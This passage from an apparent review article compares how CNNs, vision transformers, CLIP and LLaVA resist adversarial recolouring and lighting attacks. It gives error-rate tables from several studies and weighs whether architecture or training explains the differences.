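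Guidance helped more with a misleading link between hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, where the second kind of guidance raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.9%. Descriptions may help a network find the relevant part of a picture, but they don't replace training images in which colour varies.

### Colour attacks computed on a transformer

In *TRAIL*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for both. The ViT-B/32 divides each image into patches 32 pixels wide. Five attacks change colours. The other three, ACA, DiffAttack (*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, 2023) and TRAIL, use diffusion models and can alter more than colour. TRAIL fine-tunes a diffusion model on each photograph before altering it. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.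 In the last two columns, the attacker computed the altered images using the other network.

| Attack | ResNet-50, direct | ViT-B/32, direct | ResNet-50, transferred | ViT-B/32, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 87.0% | 83.7% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 96.2% | 94.5% | 25.2% | 22.7% |
| cAdv | 97.6% | 95.9% | 29.2% | 35.1% |
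| ColorFool | 67.3% | 70.8% | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 90.3% | 85.5% | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| ACA | 90.0% | 90.8% | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| DiffAttack | 96.6% | 99.5% | 61.2% | 44.9% |
| TRAIL | 99.0% | 99.9% | 68.8% | 48.4% |

When the attacker computes the images directly on each network, the two differ by less than five points on every attack, and neither is consistently more robust. Most of these attacks succeed so often that a moderate difference in robustness might not show.

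In some rows, the transformer looks more robust when the adversarial images are transferred from another network. TRAIL images computed on ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/32 in 48.4% of cases, while those computed on ViT-B/32 fool ResNet-50 in 68.8%. But TRAIL succeeds on nearly every image when it is computed on the transformer it attacks. For most of the colour attacks, the gap between the two transfer directions is small, so recolouring that fools one of these networks often fools the other.

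Two smaller transformers in *Natural Color Fool* were also easy to fool directly. Six colour attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of images for ViT-S and on 86% to 100% for XCiT-N12, which uses a different form of attention. The range for ResNet-18 was 93% to 100%.

### Similar transformers, different resistance

The same study also allows a comparison between ViT-S and DeiT-S, two small transformers with similar designs. The table shows their error rates under the Natural Color Fool attack, alongside those of two CNNs. For the "random colours" column, the attacker picked realistic colours at random, without using a network to guide the choice.

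| | No attack | Random colours | Attack computed on MobileNet-v2 | Attack computed on XCiT-N12 | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 34.8% | 72.8% | 65.1% | 92.9% |
| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 30.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% | 93.3% |
| ViT-S | 13.3% | 32.7% | 55.4% | 54.1% | 93.9% |
| DeiT-S | 5.8% | 11.6% | 32.6% | 36.1% | |

Random colours test only average-case robustness, but they need no source network, so the results don't depend on whether an attack transfers. They raise ViT-S's error by 19 points, about as much as for the two CNNs, but DeiT-S's by only 6. Since both transformers use attention, it either isn't what protects DeiT-S or isn't enough on its own.

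DeiT-S also does better than the other three models against images computed on MobileNet-v2, a CNN, and on XCiT-N12, a transformer. So its low error can't simply be because colours chosen to fool CNNs don't work on transformers. DeiT-S might still fail on nearly every image if the attacker computed the colours on DeiT-S itself, as ViT-S did when the colours were computed on ViT-S.

DeiT's heavy augmentation is a likely reason for its resistance. In Lengyel and colleagues' ResNets, random colour changes during training removed most of the accuracy loss on images with shifted hues. If augmentation is responsible, it seems to protect against only some kinds of recolouring. The next table shows how many percentage points four attacks computed on ResNet-18 added to each transformer's error.

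| Attack | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 31 | 16 |
| ColorFool | 22 | 3 |
| ReColorAdv | 8 | 12 |
| cAdv | 21 | 25 |

DeiT-S is much more robust to the first two attacks, which change colours a lot, but slightly less robust to ReColorAdv, which makes small changes, and cAdv, which often scatters coloured blobs over the picture. A network that has learned to ignore the overall tint might still respond to such blobs as a new pattern. This would fit the idea that colour and texture are separate weaknesses, but blobs can't be the whole explanation because they don't account for the ReColorAdv result.

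### Where modern CNNs fit in

If attention were the main protection, transformers as a group should resist transferred attacks better than CNNs. Xue and colleagues' results let us check this across a wider range of networks. The attacker computed all the adversarial images on ResNet-50. The networks differ in clean accuracy, so the table gives the net share of correct answers that each one lost.

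| Network | Hue and saturation shift | Natural Color Fool | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 42% | 66% | 86% |
| ResNet-152 | 24% | 57% | 86% |
| Inception v3 | 14% | 36% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 18% | 30% | 68% |
| ViT-B/32 | 26% | 44% | 42% |
| Swin-B | 14% | 22% | 66% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9% | 11% | 57% |

The CNNs Inception and EfficientNet resisted both colour attacks better than ViT-B/32 did, even though the attacker computed the images on a CNN, which should have favoured the transformer. Swin-B did better still. Poor transfer from CNNs doesn't fully explain its low error, which was only slightly higher on Natural Color Fool images computed on ViT-B/32 (27.7%) than on those computed on a CNN (25.0%).

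The order changes under TRAIL, where ViT-B/32 lost the least and Swin-B lost nearly as much as EfficientNet. Resistance to recolouring evidently does not carry over to an attack that can also change other features.

Results for ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, suggest that the division between CNNs and transformers is even less important. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* found that DiffAttack images computed on ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 24% for VGG-19, 41% for ConvNeXt, 44% for Swin-B and 49% for ViT-B, so ConvNeXt was closer to the transformers than to the older CNN. Images computed on ConvNeXt reduced Swin-B's accuracy to 11%, almost as low as the 10% from images computed on Swin-B itself. They reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only to 21%, although it is also a CNN.

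Whether attacks transfer from CNNs to transformers also depends on the attack. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that gradient-based attacks computed on Inception v3 succeeded much less often against ViT-B/16 than attacks computed on ViT-B/16 did against Inception v3. By contrast, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters a compressed representation of the image. Its images computed on VGG-16 had an average success rate of 98.4% against targets that included both CNNs and transformers. The paper attributes this to smooth changes over larger areas, which affect features that both kinds of network use. Earlier failures to transfer may therefore have been due more to the attacks than to the transformers.

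### Early claims about small perturbations

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found transformers less sensitive to high-frequency patterns, the fine detail that many small perturbations exploit. Naseer and colleagues likewise list greater robustness to adversarial perturbations among the advantages of transformers. However, the first paper also found that perturbations transfer best between networks with similar structures, which is a reason for caution about calling transformers robust.

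Direct attacks can remove that advantage. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), three transformers classified 80% to 85% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Four of the six direct attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to zero, and the weakest reduced it to between 23% and 30%.

Differences in training also complicate the early comparisons. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, Torchvision's newer training recipe alone more than doubled a ResNet-50's accuracy under small perturbations. A transformer trained with heavy augmentation could therefore outperform an ordinary ResNet-50 entirely because of its recipe. A fair comparison would train both networks the same way and compute a new attack on each.

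### Vision-language models

CLIP lost the smallest share of correct answers to the colour attacks in the comparison above, but the test was fairly mild because the attacker had access only to ResNet-50. CLIP chose among 1,000 text labels without training on the ImageNet classes, and it already misclassified 30.6% of the clean photographs. The ones it got right may have been unusually easy, and so harder to spoil by recolouring. TRAIL still raised CLIP's error to 70.4%.

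Xue and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5, which combines an image encoder with a language model and answers questions about pictures:

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | CLIP error | LLaVA-1.5 error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 6.9% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 37.0% | 7.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 34.6% | 7.3% |
| cAdv | 39.6% | 8.6% |
| ColorFool | 33.9% | 6.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 38.1% | 7.6% |
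| ACA | 56.3% | 22.0% |
| TRAIL | 70.4% | 25.1% |

None of the colour attacks raised LLaVA's error by more than two points. However, LLaVA had an easier task than CLIP, because it only had to decide whether the picture belonged to its correct category, while CLIP had to choose among 1,000 classes. If an orange tabby cat turns green, CLIP might choose another breed of cat, while LLaVA can still answer yes when asked whether the animal is a tabby. A model that tends to answer yes to any question would also look robust on this test.

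The image encoder is unlikely to explain the gap between CLIP and LLaVA. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) lists CLIP ViT-L/14 as LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the same type of network that Xue and colleagues tested on its own. A fair comparison would require asking CLIP the same yes-or-no question or making LLaVA choose among several similar classes.

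A different attack was far more successful against LLaVA. The lighting study adds a bright triangular region to the picture and compares this with older attacks that use light or shadow:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Older light attack | Older shadow attack | New lighting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 68% | 67% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64% | 63% | 64% | 26% |
| OpenFlamingo | 45% | 39% | 44% | 3% |
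| InstructBLIP | 68% | 64% | 62% | 15% |

Older lighting attacks barely affected either version of LLaVA, but the new one took away more than half of their correct answers. The new attack doesn't isolate colour, because the edge of the lit triangle also adds a contour, and maps of CLIP's attention show it moving from the object towards the lit region. The results come from open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the much larger systems of 2026.

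### Shape bias, architecture or training?

Networks with more shape bias do not consistently resist recolouring better. Kim and colleagues found that Swin preferred shape less than the plain ViT on cue-conflict images, yet Swin-B lost half as many of its correct answers to Natural Color Fool as ViT-B/32 did. Swin's higher shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS fits its resistance better. But EfficientNet also resisted Natural Color Fool better than ViT-B/32, although it lost far more accuracy than the ViT when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape.

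Reliance on colour doesn't predict resistance either. Swin lost slightly more accuracy in greyscale than the ViT did, but recolouring didn't fool it more easily. The studies used different versions of these networks, though, which limits such comparisons.

Architecture may have some effect, since Swin-B resisted recolouring whether the attacker used a CNN or another transformer, but its training could equally be the reason. The contrast between ViT-S and DeiT-S is better evidence that training matters, because their designs are so similar. However, DeiT-S was also more accurate on clean images, and nobody varied the colour augmentation alone. Training each design with and without random colour changes, then attacking every version directly, would separate these effects.

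There is no comparable evidence for texture attacks. Jiang and colleagues computed tAdv images on ViT-B, but used them to test how well CNNs resist a transferred attack, not how well the transformer resists a direct one. The diffusion attacks can change colour and contours as well as texture, so they do not isolate texture. Transformers need the same direct test as CNNs, with an attack that changes only the surface pattern.
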